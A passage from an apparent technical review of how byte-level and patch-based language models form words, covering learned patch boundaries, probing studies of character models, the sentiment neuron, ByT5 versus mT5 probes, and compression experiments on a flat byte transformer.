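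Kim also found that Bwen-8B, a released model, kept at least 97% of the original Qwen tokenizer's cuts in each of 18 languages that the tokenizer fragments heavily. Many of these cuts are inside clusters. In a largely overlapping set of 17 languages, removing all such cuts from the tokenizer's output would leave 63% fewer pieces. Kim chose nearly all of these languages because the tokenizer often splits their characters, so the figure doesn't represent a typical language. In these languages, most of the boundaries that the model inherited can't mark words or morphemes, because they fall inside written characters.

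The main claim to the contrary, also about a language other than English, comes from *H-Net++*, which describes its patches for Persian as "linguistically-informed segmentation". It reports a reduction of 0.159 bits per byte compared with a Persian GPT-2 that uses BPE, after training on 1.4 billion tokens. Better prediction doesn't show that the patches follow Persian morphology. The design also gives special treatment to the zero-width non-joiner, a character that Persian writers often put between a stem and its prefix or suffix. If the patches do line up with morphemes, Persian spelling may be part of the reason.

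### Measuring boundaries by surprise

Neitemeier and colleagues test a different idea, that boundaries should fall where the next byte is hard to predict. They measure difficulty by surprisal, which is high when the model gave the byte that actually came next a low probability:

$$s_{t+1} = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

Their score, boundary enrichment, divides the average surprisal just after a boundary byte by the average over all bytes. If $b_t$ is 1 at a boundary and 0 elsewhere, then for a text of $T$ bytes

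$$B = \frac{\frac{1}{\sum_t b_t}\sum_t b_t\, s_{t+1}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_{t+1}}$$

Suppose four bytes have surprisals of 4, 1, 1 and 2 bits, which average 2. A single boundary just before the most surprising byte gives $B = 2$, and one just before either of the least surprising gives $B = 0.5$. A score near 1 means the boundaries have no particular connection with surprisal. To check against chance, Neitemeier and colleagues shifted all the boundaries along the text together, which preserves their spacing but breaks their connection with the content. Every learned pattern scored more than 30 standard deviations above the shifted versions.

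They trained models on English, German, code and mathematics. One baseline put a boundary at every fifth byte, and the others learned their boundaries.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per byte | Boundary enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at every fifth byte | About 1 billion | 0.889 | 1.00 |
| H-Net | About 1 billion | 0.670 | 1.19 |
| H-Net with smoothing over bytes | About 1 billion | 0.657 | 2.61 |
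| SOMBRERO | About 1 billion | 0.657 | 3.04 |
| H-Net | 2.19 billion | 0.613 | 2.00 |
| SOMBRERO | 2.19 billion | 0.613 | 3.13 |

The smoothing in the third row refers to the way H-Net blends the outputs of its global model. Neitemeier and colleagues blended them from byte to byte instead of from patch to patch, so that every boundary score affects the result and receives a training signal. This change alone more than doubled the enrichment score. SOMBRERO, their final design, also has a small extra loss:

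$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - P_{t+1} - p_t)^2$$

$P_{t+1}$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next byte, and $p_t$ is the boundary score. The loss raises the boundary score wherever that probability was low, so SOMBRERO's high enrichment is partly a result of its training loss. Adding the same loss to the original H-Net improved its prediction by 0.006 bits per byte according to the published scores, although the paper's text gives the gain as 0.037.

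H-Net scores low at the smaller size because of where it puts boundaries. In the paper's examples, SOMBRERO usually puts a boundary on the space before a word, while the paper's H-Net tends to put it on the word's first letter. A boundary gives the model extra computation for predicting the next byte. In "the cat", a boundary on the space helps the model predict the "c", which is hard, while a boundary on the "c" helps it predict the "a", which is usually easier. In a picture with coloured patches, both models would seem to have found the words, even though they use the extra computation for different predictions.

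Hwang and colleagues' H-Net put most of its boundaries on the spaces themselves. Neitemeier and colleagues used different data, deeper encoders and a stronger penalty on patch length, any of which could explain the difference. An auditor can't assume that two H-Nets split text in the same places just because they share a design.

The results at 2.19 billion parameters are the most useful for auditing. At that size, H-Net and SOMBRERO predict text equally well, although their boundaries differ considerably in how closely they follow difficulty. H-Net even scored slightly higher on eight question-answering tests, 47.3% to 46.3%. Placement matters up to a point, since cutting at every fifth byte was far worse at the smaller size. Beyond that point, models with different boundaries can perform equally well, so an auditor can infer little about what a model has learned from its boundaries alone.

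In artificial strings, the learned boundaries respond to patterns that have no meaning. When the digits 1 to 9 repeat, SOMBRERO soon stops placing boundaries inside the sequence, then adds one where a digit is missing. It also puts a boundary on the second character of every text, whatever that character is. In the string "1C2D1C3F2D1C4G3F2D", each digit determines the next letter, but the digits come in no predictable order. Both models use their extra computation to predict the digits, where it can't help. The boundaries don't mark the pairing of each digit with its letter, which is the only pattern to learn in this string.

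### Spending computation and forming a concept

A patch boundary determines when the global model runs and which vector it receives, but a concept need not be complete at that boundary. The local encoder could have recognised the word a few bytes earlier, or the global model could combine several patches in a later layer. Subword models already combine tokens this way when they build a representation of "northeastern" from its four tokens. Researchers still had to search the layers to find where this happens, because the token boundaries show only how the word was split.

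A patch that matches a word exactly doesn't necessarily correspond to a concept. "Bank" can be a single patch before the model has distinguished its financial meaning from its river meaning.

Boundaries can also be missing where a model has to calculate something, as the Byte Latent Transformer's arithmetic shows. In one test in *When the next byte's type is fixed*, a language model rewrote the worked solutions as prose. With a tight limit on the number of patches, the entropy rule started a patch at 75.5% of the computed values that followed a plain space and at none of those that followed a dollar sign. A dollar sign keeps the entropy low, as an equals sign does, because a digit nearly always follows. The two groups contain different values, so the comparison is imperfect, but the byte before a number clearly has a strong influence on whether the number gets its own patch.

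The same preprint also compares the entropy rule with a simple lookup table that places boundaries based on the previous two bytes. Models of 50 million parameters trained from scratch got 57.5% of computed results exactly right with the table and 20.7% with the entropy rule. But the entropy rule gave better predictions of text in general, at 1.416 bits per byte compared with 1.446 for the table. So boundaries that suit prediction overall can be poor for a particular calculation.

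The table contains no information about what a number means. It reflects a pattern in the solutions used to build it, where new values tend to follow an equals sign or a dollar sign. In the prose versions, many values follow a plain space, and the table's accuracy in a billion-parameter model went from 42.1 points above the entropy rule's to 8.9 points below. These accuracies also come from models that received the correct preceding text at every step. When the small models had to solve problems from the beginning, they got almost none right.

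*Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) proposes a more direct test of how much a model's abilities depend on its patch boundaries. Haltiuk hypothesizes that Bolmo's byte predictions and patch boundaries can each change almost independently of the other. One planned experiment would transfer an ability from one Bolmo model to another while the second keeps its own boundaries. Another would retrain a model's boundaries while holding its byte predictions fixed. Haltiuk expects this to be difficult because moving the boundaries changes the vectors that the global model receives. If the retraining worked, a model could have the same knowledge with two different sets of patches, which would be strong evidence against using patches as a map of concepts. Haltiuk has so far published only preliminary measurements.

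### Direct tests on 31 small models

*H-Net dynamic-chunking pilot models*, released on Hugging Face in 2026 by an account called AdaptiveChunking, comes closer than any other published work to directly testing whether learned patches are units of language or meaning. It contains 31 small H-Nets, each with 22.5 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps. Thirty of them form ten groups of three, and the other was trained only on English. The groups share their data and computing budget but differ in the training objective for the boundaries. For example, one group learned its boundaries in the normal way, and another trained without H-Net's smoothing step.

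One test compared the boundaries with morphemes, using a score called F1. If a model makes $P$ cuts, the correct analysis has $G$, and $T$ of them coincide, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{P + G}$$

"Unhappiness" has three morphemes (un, happi, ness), so two of its ten gaps between letters are morpheme boundaries. One cut after "un" gives an F1 of 0.67. Cutting in all ten gaps gives 0.33, and five random cuts give 0.29 on average, although neither uses any knowledge of English. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline that makes the same number of cuts at random. The H-Nets scored at or below that baseline.

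A score below random is odd, because it means the boundaries tend to avoid morpheme edges. One possible reason is the one-byte offset that Neitemeier and colleagues observed. A model that detected every morpheme in "unhappiness" but marked each boundary one letter late would score zero. The model card doesn't describe how positions were matched, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

A second experiment tested whether knowing the words and morphemes helps to predict where the model will place patch boundaries. It measured a classifier's AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen boundary byte above a randomly chosen non-boundary byte. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier started with features labelled "computational" in the card, presumably including how hard each byte is to predict. Adding the correct word and morpheme boundaries raised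 the AUROC by at most 0.001 in each of nine languages, which is at most one more correctly ordered pair in a thousand.

The H-Nets may still cut at the edges of words. The first letter of a word is often hard to predict, so measures of difficulty already contain much of the information about where words begin. The result shows that once those measures are available, linguistic knowledge adds almost nothing to predicting the boundaries, as expected if the boundaries follow difficulty and fall at word edges only where the text is hard to predict.

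The third test was an intervention, and it matters most for auditing. The researchers swapped activations in spans that lined up with the model's patches and in spans that didn't. If each patch held a self-contained piece of information, swapping a whole patch should have a distinctly larger effect than swapping parts of two neighbours, but in 28 comparisons the difference never exceeded twice the standard deviation between training runs. Completely removing the patch pathway raised the loss by 0.34 nats (about 0.49 bits) per byte, equivalent to a 29% drop in the geometric mean probability of the correct byte. So the models did use information from the patches, but it wasn't concentrated in individual ones. The card describes it as "additive and diffuse across chunks".

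Two parts of H-Net's design could explain this. Its encoder carries information from earlier text into later patch vectors, and its smoothing step mixes the outputs of neighbouring patches. Separate results for the three models trained without smoothing would show how much that step contributes, but the card doesn't give them.

According to the card, the boundaries also settled late in training. In all 36 combinations of language and training run, prediction reached half of its total improvement before the boundaries reached half of their total change. That suggests the models learned a good deal about text before their patches settled. Neitemeier and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this delay. H-Net's boundary score compares two vectors. Before training, these vectors are random, and random vectors of this size are nearly always about equally dissimilar, so every score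 starts close to 0.5. Clear decisions become possible only after the encoder has learned useful features. The delay may therefore come from H-Net's formula and might not occur in other patch-based models.

All of these results are tentative because the models are so small. The H-Nets that Hwang and colleagues trained on English are at least 30 times larger. The card estimates that the global network improves prediction by only about 0.07 bits per byte at this scale, so it may have contained little to localise. Larger models or two-stage models might form clearer units, but this release doesn't include any two-stage models.

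Three runs per condition also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs, so the intervention could have missed a moderate effect. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* mentions effects that appeared with two training runs but could no longer be detected with five. The model card lists no authors and gives each result in about a line, with supporting data in separate datasets. The release includes training logs but only the final weights, so nobody can examine the models partway through training. There appears to be no accompanying paper or independent replication.

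Even so, these are the only published tests that compare learned boundaries with a random baseline and then intervene on the patches. Hwang and colleagues have released their trained models, in which the global network does far more of the computation. Anyone could repeat the swaps on those models, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

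## What have probes found inside character-level and byte-level models?

A patch boundary shows only how a model grouped its input, so finding the words themselves requires examining the activations. Researchers were doing this years before patch-based models existed, mostly in small networks that read letters or speech sounds. They asked where words end and what grammatical form they have. These questions are more limited than asking what a word means, but they concern the same step from separate characters to a word.

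### A unit that marks the ends of words

The early models are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They read one character at a time and, like MambaByte, carry forward a fixed-size summary. The summary is a list of numbers, each the activation of one hidden unit.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained an LSTM with 256 hidden units on a 7-million-character sample of English Wikipedia, treating spaces as ordinary characters. They then ran the training text through the model again and listed the five places where each unit was most active. About 40 units had patterns that a person could interpret. One of them peaked at the ends of words, but also inside words, after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

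Kementchedjhieva and Lopez think this unit more likely marks the end of a familiar string than just predicts the next space, because its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the model gave to a space.

A probe trained to find morpheme boundaries inside words reached an F1 score of 53.3%. It did much better where the letters so far could be a complete word, as in "drink" + "ing" (68.9%), than where they couldn't, as in "dis" + "like" (27.6%). It also wrongly split "antenna" after "ant", which is itself a word. The model seems to have learned morpheme boundaries mostly as a by-product of learning word boundaries. The probe may account for part of the score, because it was an LSTM and could combine evidence from several characters.

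This model was trained on text with spaces, which mark where words end. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained LSTMs on English, German and Italian Wikipedia with the spaces deleted and the punctuation kept, then looked for units whose activation correlated with the last letter of a word. The best unit's correlation was 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian.

To see how much of the boundary information that one unit carried, they compared a probe that applied a single threshold to the best unit with a probe that used the whole hidden layer. They tested both on ordinary running text and on a harder set that had equal numbers of word-final and other positions and shared no words with the probe's training data.

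| Language | Running text, one unit (F1) | Running text, all units (F1) | New words, one unit (accuracy) | New words, all units (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.7% | 93.0% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 86.6% | 91.9% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 85.6% | 92.2% | 75.5% | 82.9% |

A single number therefore provides most of the information that a probe gets from the whole layer. In German, using only that number worked slightly better on new words, perhaps because 1,000 training examples are few for a probe with over a thousand inputs.

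The unit's mistakes in German help show what it responds to. It often missed the boundary between words in common sequences such as *bis zu* ("up to") and "Los Angeles". It also split *haupt* ("main") from the rest of compounds like *Hauptstadt* ("capital city"), and *sie* ("she") from the rest of *sieben* ("seven"). Hahn and Baroni conclude that the unit tracks linguistic boundaries at several levels, including the word.

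An auditor who found such a unit would have a good guide to where the model treats a string as complete. The unit wouldn't show which string it was, because it peaks after both "cat" and "dog". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez say they were lucky to find a unit so easy to interpret and warn that other models may not have one, though Hahn and Baroni's three LSTMs suggest that the finding wasn't just luck.

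### Grammar without a word list

Hahn and Baroni next tested whether the model's state after the last letter of a word reflects the word's part of speech. They trained a probe on just 20 words to separate nouns from verbs. They used only words with the same ending, such as German *Westen* ("west") and *stehen* ("to stand"), so that the probe couldn't rely on the ending. It was right 89.0% of the time in German and 95.0% in Italian.

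Other letters in the word could still be a clue. The control was a second network that had learned only to reproduce single words and so had never seen one in a sentence. It scored 65.1% in German and 82.8% in Italian. Spelling alone doesn't explain the gap between the two networks' scores. The first network scored higher in Italian than in German, but its lead over the control was smaller in Italian, at only 12 points.

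A model with a fixed list of 50,000 words did better still on words in its list, at 97.4% accuracy in German. But 92.3% of the German test words weren't on the list, and its accuracy fell to 53.5% with random guesses for those words. Subword vocabularies avoid most of this problem because they can build a missing word from pieces.

Grammatical number was harder to decode. Hahn and Baroni trained a probe on German plurals that end in *-n*, *-s* or *-e*, then tested it on plurals formed only by changing a vowel, such as *Apfel* and *Äpfel* ("apple" and "apples"). A probe that had learned only the endings would fail this test. The probe's accuracy was 60.8% on the LSTM, 51.9% on the network trained only on spelling, and 74.2% on the word-based model. So the LSTM has a representation of "plural" that is partly independent of spelling, but it is weak. This matters for input bindings because a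 representation that changes with the ending is closer to a record of the spelling than to a meaning.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used the model's own predictions to test whether it had learned which suffixes attach to which classes of word. In English, for example, *-ment* follows verbs and *-hood* follows nouns. They took made-up words that the model had generated, such as "restruct" and "cosmony", and used a probe to label them as verbs, nouns or adjectives. They then measured the probability the model gave each of 19 suffixes after these words. Eleven suffixes were most probable after the right class of word. The paper calls this "almost 70%", but it is 58%. A model with no preference would get about six right by chance. This is modest evidence about whether the model uses word class in its predictions, which a probe's accuracy does not measure.

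### Word boundaries in 31 languages

Transformers' predictions also reflect word boundaries, even though transformers have no single running summary. In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) trained a flat transformer with 64 layers and 235 million parameters. For each character in a sample passage, they plotted the entropy of the prediction, the loss on the character that came next, and that character's rank among the candidates. The model was least certain at the first letter of a word and became more confident as the word went on. The plot covers only one passage, with its spaces still in place.

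In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) turned these measures into a method for finding words and tested it much more widely. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on transcripts of speech around children, written as phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The transcripts marked where utterances ended but not where words ended. The smallest models had 400,000 parameters and about 20,000 words of training data in each of 31 languages. The largest had 19 million parameters and about 5 million words, in English only.

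They used the harder of Hahn and Baroni's two tests, with balanced positions and no shared words, and applied a linear probe to the final layer. In all 31 languages, the probe did significantly better on the trained model than on the same model before training. Accuracy rose when the training data grew from about 20,000 words to about 180,000, but hardly improved after that.

The untrained models turned out to be just as instructive. Because half of the test positions are word-final, Hahn and Baroni had taken 50% as chance. But probes on models with random weights scored between 51% in French and 68% in Italian. A random network still passes on which phoneme it has just received, and the vowels *a*, *e*, *i* and *o* end 84% of the Italian words. The probe can learn that pattern by itself. Goriely and Buttery measured how predictable word endings are in each language with a normalised entropy,

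$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of words that end in phoneme $i$ and $n$ is the number of phonemes. It is 0 if all words end in the same sound and 1 if every sound is equally common at the end. Italian had the lowest value, 0.51, and French the highest, 0.84. Across languages, it had a correlation of −0.69 with the accuracy of the untrained probes. Hahn and Baroni's Italian score of 82.9% on new words probably includes some of this effect. Nobody can simply subtract 18 points from it, though, since their model read letters from Wikipedia instead of phonemes.

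The second method needs no probe and places a word boundary wherever a measure peaks, exceeds a threshold, or jumps by more than a threshold. Goriely and Buttery added a fourth measure, the probability that the utterance ends at that point, to the three from Al-Rfou and colleagues. It worked best in 17 of the 31 languages for the smallest models, 12 of 17 for the next size, and 8 of 11 for the size after that. Entropy was best in 1, 5 and 3 languages, respectively. The fourth measure's success makes sense because an utterance can end only where a word ends.

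The Byte Latent Transformer uses entropy to divide bytes into patches, with the same threshold and jump rules, a parallel Goriely and Buttery point out. Their results are another reason not to expect its patches to match words, since entropy was rarely the best guide to word boundaries in the small models where they compared several measures.

Their scores don't show which languages are easier, because random cuts hit more word boundaries when words are short. Before any training, this method reached an F1 of 55% in Cantonese, where words averaged 2.4 phonemes in these transcripts, and 20% in Quechua, where they averaged 6.2.

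### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that a byte-level model represented sentiment, a more abstract feature than word boundaries or plurals. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fed it IMDB film reviews and trained a classifier on its final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

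With a threshold on a single unit, the classifier identified sentiment correctly 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% when it used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

They also held the unit at fixed values while the model wrote. At 1, the model produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products. This showed that changing the unit changed the text, which a probe can't show. But the evidence is a handful of samples, and some of the "negative" reviews contain praise. They didn't count how often the change worked or try it with other units.

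Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that the sentiment unit holds nearly all the information about sentiment. They trained a similar model and found a similar unit, so the unit isn't an accident of one training run. When they removed it from the classifier's inputs, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.28% to 91.77%, while accuracy on shorter film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets outperformed the sentiment unit on the short reviews. Comparing 100 units with one favors the random sets, but the result still shows that plenty of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the state.

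This refutes the claim that the unit holds almost everything, but the unit may still affect what the model generates. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input after the model had processed the text, so they didn't change anything inside the model. To learn whether the model needs the unit, someone would have to hold it at a neutral value while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become.

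Sentiment may be represented by a weighted mix of many units rather than by a single unit. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that one such mix, a direction in activation space, captures most of the sentiment information in a range of later models, and supports this with interventions. If the same were true of the 2017 model, one unit could be close to that direction while many others also carried some of the information.

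Donnelly and Roegiest also tested where to read a model's state. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, whatever its opinion. Accuracy with the final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, but when they averaged the states over the whole review, it stayed at 89.13%. On full-length IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one added word but not with ten. The final state therefore gives a lot of weight to the most recent text. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a blog post on the original work, acknowledges a related weakness on long documents and another on text unlike reviews.

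The sentiment neuron tracks the tone of a passage rather than linking a particular string to its meaning, so it isn't an input binding. But it does show that researchers can name what they find in a byte-level model without a vocabulary. Radford and colleagues used labelled reviews to identify what the neuron tracks. The same method works for any feature if someone can collect labelled examples of it, though a person has to think of the feature first.

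### The same probes on mT5 and ByT5

None of these studies compares a byte model with a similar subword model. For the closest comparison, the preprint *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) probed the "Base" versions of mT5 and ByT5. Both models learned to fill in missing passages in the same multilingual text.

The study used 43 tasks in 17 languages. Each task was to predict one grammatical property of a word in a sentence (its number, tense, gender or case). The model processed the whole sentence, and a small nonlinear network, the probe, predicted the property from the activation at the word's last unit, which is a subword token in mT5 and a byte in ByT5. Each probe had 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples. For comparison, the study ran the same probes on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

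| Property | ByT5 | mT5 | ByT5 minus mT5, in points | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 85.16% | 76.85% | +8.31 | 77.61% |
| Number | 93.56% | 93.75% | −0.19 | 88.15% |
| Case | 69.16% | 71.53% | −2.37 | 55.49% |
| Tense | 72.44% | 80.30% | −7.86 | 80.89% |
| All 43 tasks | 82.86% | 82.57% | +0.29 | 77.52% |

These averages come from the final layer, where the two models look equal. The layer-by-layer curves differ mainly at the start. Accuracy at the embedding layer is lower in ByT5 than in mT5, but it rises considerably more at ByT5's first layer than at mT5's. After that, the curves have similar shapes. They are nearly flat in English, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese, Hebrew and Basque. In the other languages, they peak in the middle and dip slightly towards the end. Dang, Raviv and Galke conclude that ByT5 needs more layers to reach comparable results.

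ByT5 starts low because its last unit for "books" is only the embedding row for the byte *s*, while in mT5 the last unit may be the row for the whole word. The curves show that ByT5 makes up much of the difference as soon as attention can bring in other bytes.

### How far the comparison holds

The near-tie in the averages is unreliable. ByT5's scores on the individual tasks, which the paper also lists, average 82.26% rather than the reported 82.86%, which puts mT5 slightly ahead. Several of the individual scores are also suspiciously low. mT5 gets 8.46% on Russian gender, which has three possible answers, and 13.00% on Hindi case, which has two. ByT5 gets 9.59% on Russian tense. A probe that found no information would score near chance, so scores far below chance suggest a fault in the labels or in the probe's training.

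In six tasks, one of the two models scores below uniform random guessing. Excluding those tasks, mT5 averages 89.7% and ByT5 86.7%. This gap isn't reliable evidence that mT5 is better, because Dang, Raviv and Galke ran each experiment only once, and with 200 test words a score of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The safest reading is that probes can recover most of these properties from both models, and that the data are insufficient to establish small differences between them.

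The French tense scores are another reason for caution. fastText reaches 91.08% with no context, while mT5 gets 21.29% and ByT5 46.30%. The form of the word evidently shows the tense in most cases, and it would be surprising if two large models had lost that information.

Comparing ByT5 and mT5 layer by layer is harder than comparing their averages. ByT5's encoder has three times as many layers as its decoder, while mT5 doesn't have this imbalance. The layers also differ in size. Most of mT5's parameters are in its vocabulary tables, which leaves about 200 million for its layers, compared with about 580 million for ByT5's. The same layer number therefore reflects different amounts of processing in the two models, and a property that appears one layer later in ByT5 may appear at the same relative depth as in mT5, or after much more computation.

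Linear probes scored only about two points lower than the nonlinear probes on both models, at 80.37% for mT5 and 80.61% for ByT5. A nonlinear probe can learn to combine letters into an answer that the model never computed, but this is less of a concern here because linear probes have little room to do so and scored nearly as well.

Reading from the last unit is a more serious problem. When Dang, Raviv and Galke instead averaged the activations over all units of the word, accuracy fell to 75.28% for mT5 and 76.40% for ByT5. They suggest that a word's information is mostly in its last token. That would be expected in a model that reads only from left to right, but mT5 and ByT5 read in both directions.

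Suffixes are another possible explanation. Most of these languages mark number, tense and case at the end of a word, so the last byte is close to the letters that mark them. The last byte might be the best place to detect that the German word *Radios* is plural, even if ByT5 represents the concept of a radio elsewhere. Testing vowel-change plurals like *Äpfel*, which Hahn and Baroni used, would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would testing languages that mark grammar with prefixes.

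### Presence and use

Even a highly accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the activation at the end of "cats" still contains the last letter. A probe trained on English nouns could then identify most plurals from the *s* alone, even if the model computed grammatical number in some other way. In that case, deleting the letter information from the activation might not change the model's output.

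Goriely and Buttery's untrained models are an example of this. They hadn't learned to predict anything, so they made no use of word boundaries, yet the Italian probe was right 68% of the time. Dang, Raviv and Galke used fastText, which is a good control for what a word's form reveals without context. But they didn't probe untrained copies of mT5 and ByT5, so their results can't show how much of ByT5's jump at the first layer comes from training. Even random attention mixes neighbouring letters into the last position, which could help a probe recognise a suffix.

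A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the probe may have trained badly, as some of the below-chance scores suggest.

### Deeper, spread out or only delayed?

Removing the tokenizer could move a binding to deeper layers, spread it over more positions, or only delay it while the first layers combine the letters. The evidence best supports a delay. ByT5 starts with less information than mT5 at the end of a word, gains a lot in its first layer, and ends up roughly level with it. Probes don't show how much computation the delay involves, because the two models' layers aren't comparable.

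There is little sign that using bytes permanently moves grammatical information to deeper layers. If it did, accuracy would peak at a later stage of processing in ByT5 than in the other model, but in both models it peaks from the middle layers onwards in the languages where it changes much.

It is still unclear whether byte-level models spread information about a word across its bytes. Averaging over the word lowers scores by similar amounts in both models, 7.3 points in mT5 and 6.5 in ByT5, so there is no sign that ByT5 relies more on the earlier parts of a word. But this is a poor test, because averaging can blur information that is clear at each position. Probing each byte separately would be better. The sentiment results concern a different kind of spreading, over many hidden units at one position, which makes a feature harder to isolate but no harder to locate in the text.

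These findings all concern grammar. Number and tense often depend on a letter or two, and a model could represent them several layers before it has identified the noun or verb they belong to. To find out where a byte model represents the word itself, and whether its answers depend on that representation, researchers need to intervene at byte positions. They have begun to try this on a flat byte transformer.

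## Where does a byte transformer without patches assemble words?

In an October 2026 preprint, Wang and colleagues studied a flat byte transformer with about one billion parameters. They report that attention in its middle layers concentrates on a few positions near the ends of words, and that some of its late layers can run on averages of neighbouring bytes with little loss of performance. They conclude that the model has learned to group text on its own, much as a tokenizer would. The findings are consistent with that conclusion but also with other explanations, and neither experiment identifies the layer where the model combines letters into a word.

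### The model and its subword counterpart

Only seven of the model's 28 layers use ordinary attention, so attention maps exist for just a quarter of the layers. The other 21 use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that carries a running summary, as MambaByte does.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a subword model with the same depth, width and mix of layer types. The two models still differ in ways that affect how to interpret the results.

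| | Byte model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, without input tables | 1.02 billion | 1.11 billion |
| Vocabulary | 256 | 49,152 |
| Hash rows for longer strings | 131,072 | None |
| Reach of each convolution | 16 bytes | 4 tokens, or about 18 bytes |
| Early training on averages of four neighbours | First 30% of updates | None |
| Text seen in training | About 159 billion bytes | About 96 billion bytes |

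The amounts of text follow from the published batch sizes and training schedules. The hash rows work as they do in the Byte Latent Transformer, but cover only strings of five to eight bytes. These rows add about 235 million parameters. The convolutions belong to the Gated DeltaNet layers and mix each position with the positions just before it.

The early training on averages comes from *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026). During that phase, the byte model reads bytes in groups of four. It receives the average of each group's embeddings as a single vector and predicts which bytes the next group contains, but not their order. It then switches to ordinary next-byte prediction for the rest of its training.

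The resulting model is competent for its size, averaging 54.3% on 21 question-answering tasks, compared with 52.8% for the subword model. But Wang and colleagues found that subword models predicted text better when both kinds used the same amount of compute.

### Copying words without spaces

The prompt in the first experiment contained an instruction to copy a string, the string, and then the copy, so the model didn't have to generate the copy. Wang and colleagues wrote ten six-word phrases, with five letters in every word, and removed the spaces, so "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" became "quietbirdscrossoceanwavesdaily". For each byte of the copy, they recorded which bytes of the original string the model attended to just before predicting that byte.

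In the middle layers, attention gathered on a few source positions near the ends of words, and several predictions in a row drew on the same position. If the model had copied letter by letter, each prediction would have drawn on a different source byte, and the attention map would have shown a diagonal line. A similar pattern of attention near word endings appeared in layer 24 when spaces, vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and" separated the words, so it doesn't depend on one separator.

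One would expect this if the model stored a word near its last byte and read it from there. Feucht and colleagues found that, in subword models, the heads that copy whole words similarly tend to attend to a word's last token.

However, the choice of test words makes the result hard to interpret. Every word has five letters, and the shortest string in the hash tables also has five bytes. At the *t* of "quiet", the model therefore looks up a row for exactly "quiet" before any layer has run. One byte later, the five-byte string is "uietb", which spans two words. A lookup matches a word exactly only at that word's last byte. Attention might concentrate there because the lookup has already supplied the word, which would leave the layers little to assemble.

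The convolutions add to the problem, because a window of 16 bytes covers three of the test words. Before the first attention layer, a position near the end of "cross" could already contain information about "quiet" and "birds". Words of nine letters or more, such as "crocodile", would be a better test because no hash string is long enough to cover them. Wang and colleagues also trained smaller models without hash rows for their scaling experiments, and the copying test could show whether the pattern also appears in them.

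The maps are also limited by how they were built. They average the raw attention weights over all heads and all ten phrases, and each row is then rescaled so that the weights on the source string add up to one. A layer that hardly attends to the source can therefore look just as focused as one that attends to nothing else.

Raw attention weights can also be high at positions that contribute almost nothing, so Feucht and colleagues multiplied each weight by the size of the vector it scales. They also copied the output of individual heads from one run into another to measure how much each head helped to copy whole words. Across the heads of Llama-2-7B, this effect correlated at only 0.44 with attention to the word's last token. Attention is therefore a reasonable way to choose where to intervene, but measuring a head's effect still requires the intervention.

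### Running late layers on averages

Wang and colleagues agree that attention maps can't establish whether the gathered information is enough for later computation. In their second experiment, they made some of the layers work on a shorter sequence, without changing any weights. With layers 21 to 27 as the chosen range, the procedure is:

1. A separate byte model with 200 million parameters reads the prompt, and Wang and colleagues record its loss on each byte. Roughly the quarter of bytes with the highest loss each start a new span, so a span averages about four bytes.
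2. The large model runs layers 1 to 20 on every byte as usual. This gives an activation $h_i$ for each byte $i$.
3. The activations in each span $P_j$ are replaced, for the next seven layers only, by their average:

$$z_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{i \in P_j} h_i$$

4. Layers 21 to 27 process these averages. The total change they make to $z_j$ is $\Delta_j$.
5. Each byte takes back its own activation from layer 20 and adds the change from the latest span that is complete at that point, which has the number $j(i)$:

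$$\hat{h}_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$$

6. Layer 28 runs on every byte and makes the prediction.

If the first span has four bytes and the second has three, the fifth and sixth bytes receive the change from the first span, because the second isn't complete until the seventh byte. This prevents a byte from receiving information about later text. Each byte the model generates forms its own span, so only the prompt gets shorter.

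Wang and colleagues tried 36 ranges of layers on nine tasks, including science questions, questions about images, and CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and character manipulation. The byte model performed better when the compressed range began later, with a clear improvement from about layer 17. With layers 21 to 27 compressed, it stayed close to its normal performance on every task. The subword model got substantially worse for almost every range.

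Each score is reported as a percentage of the model's normal score, which can make losses look small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the byte model normally scores about 36%. Random guessing would still give about 70% of that score. CUTE shows losses more clearly because the byte model normally gets nearly everything right.

### Why compression may do so little harm

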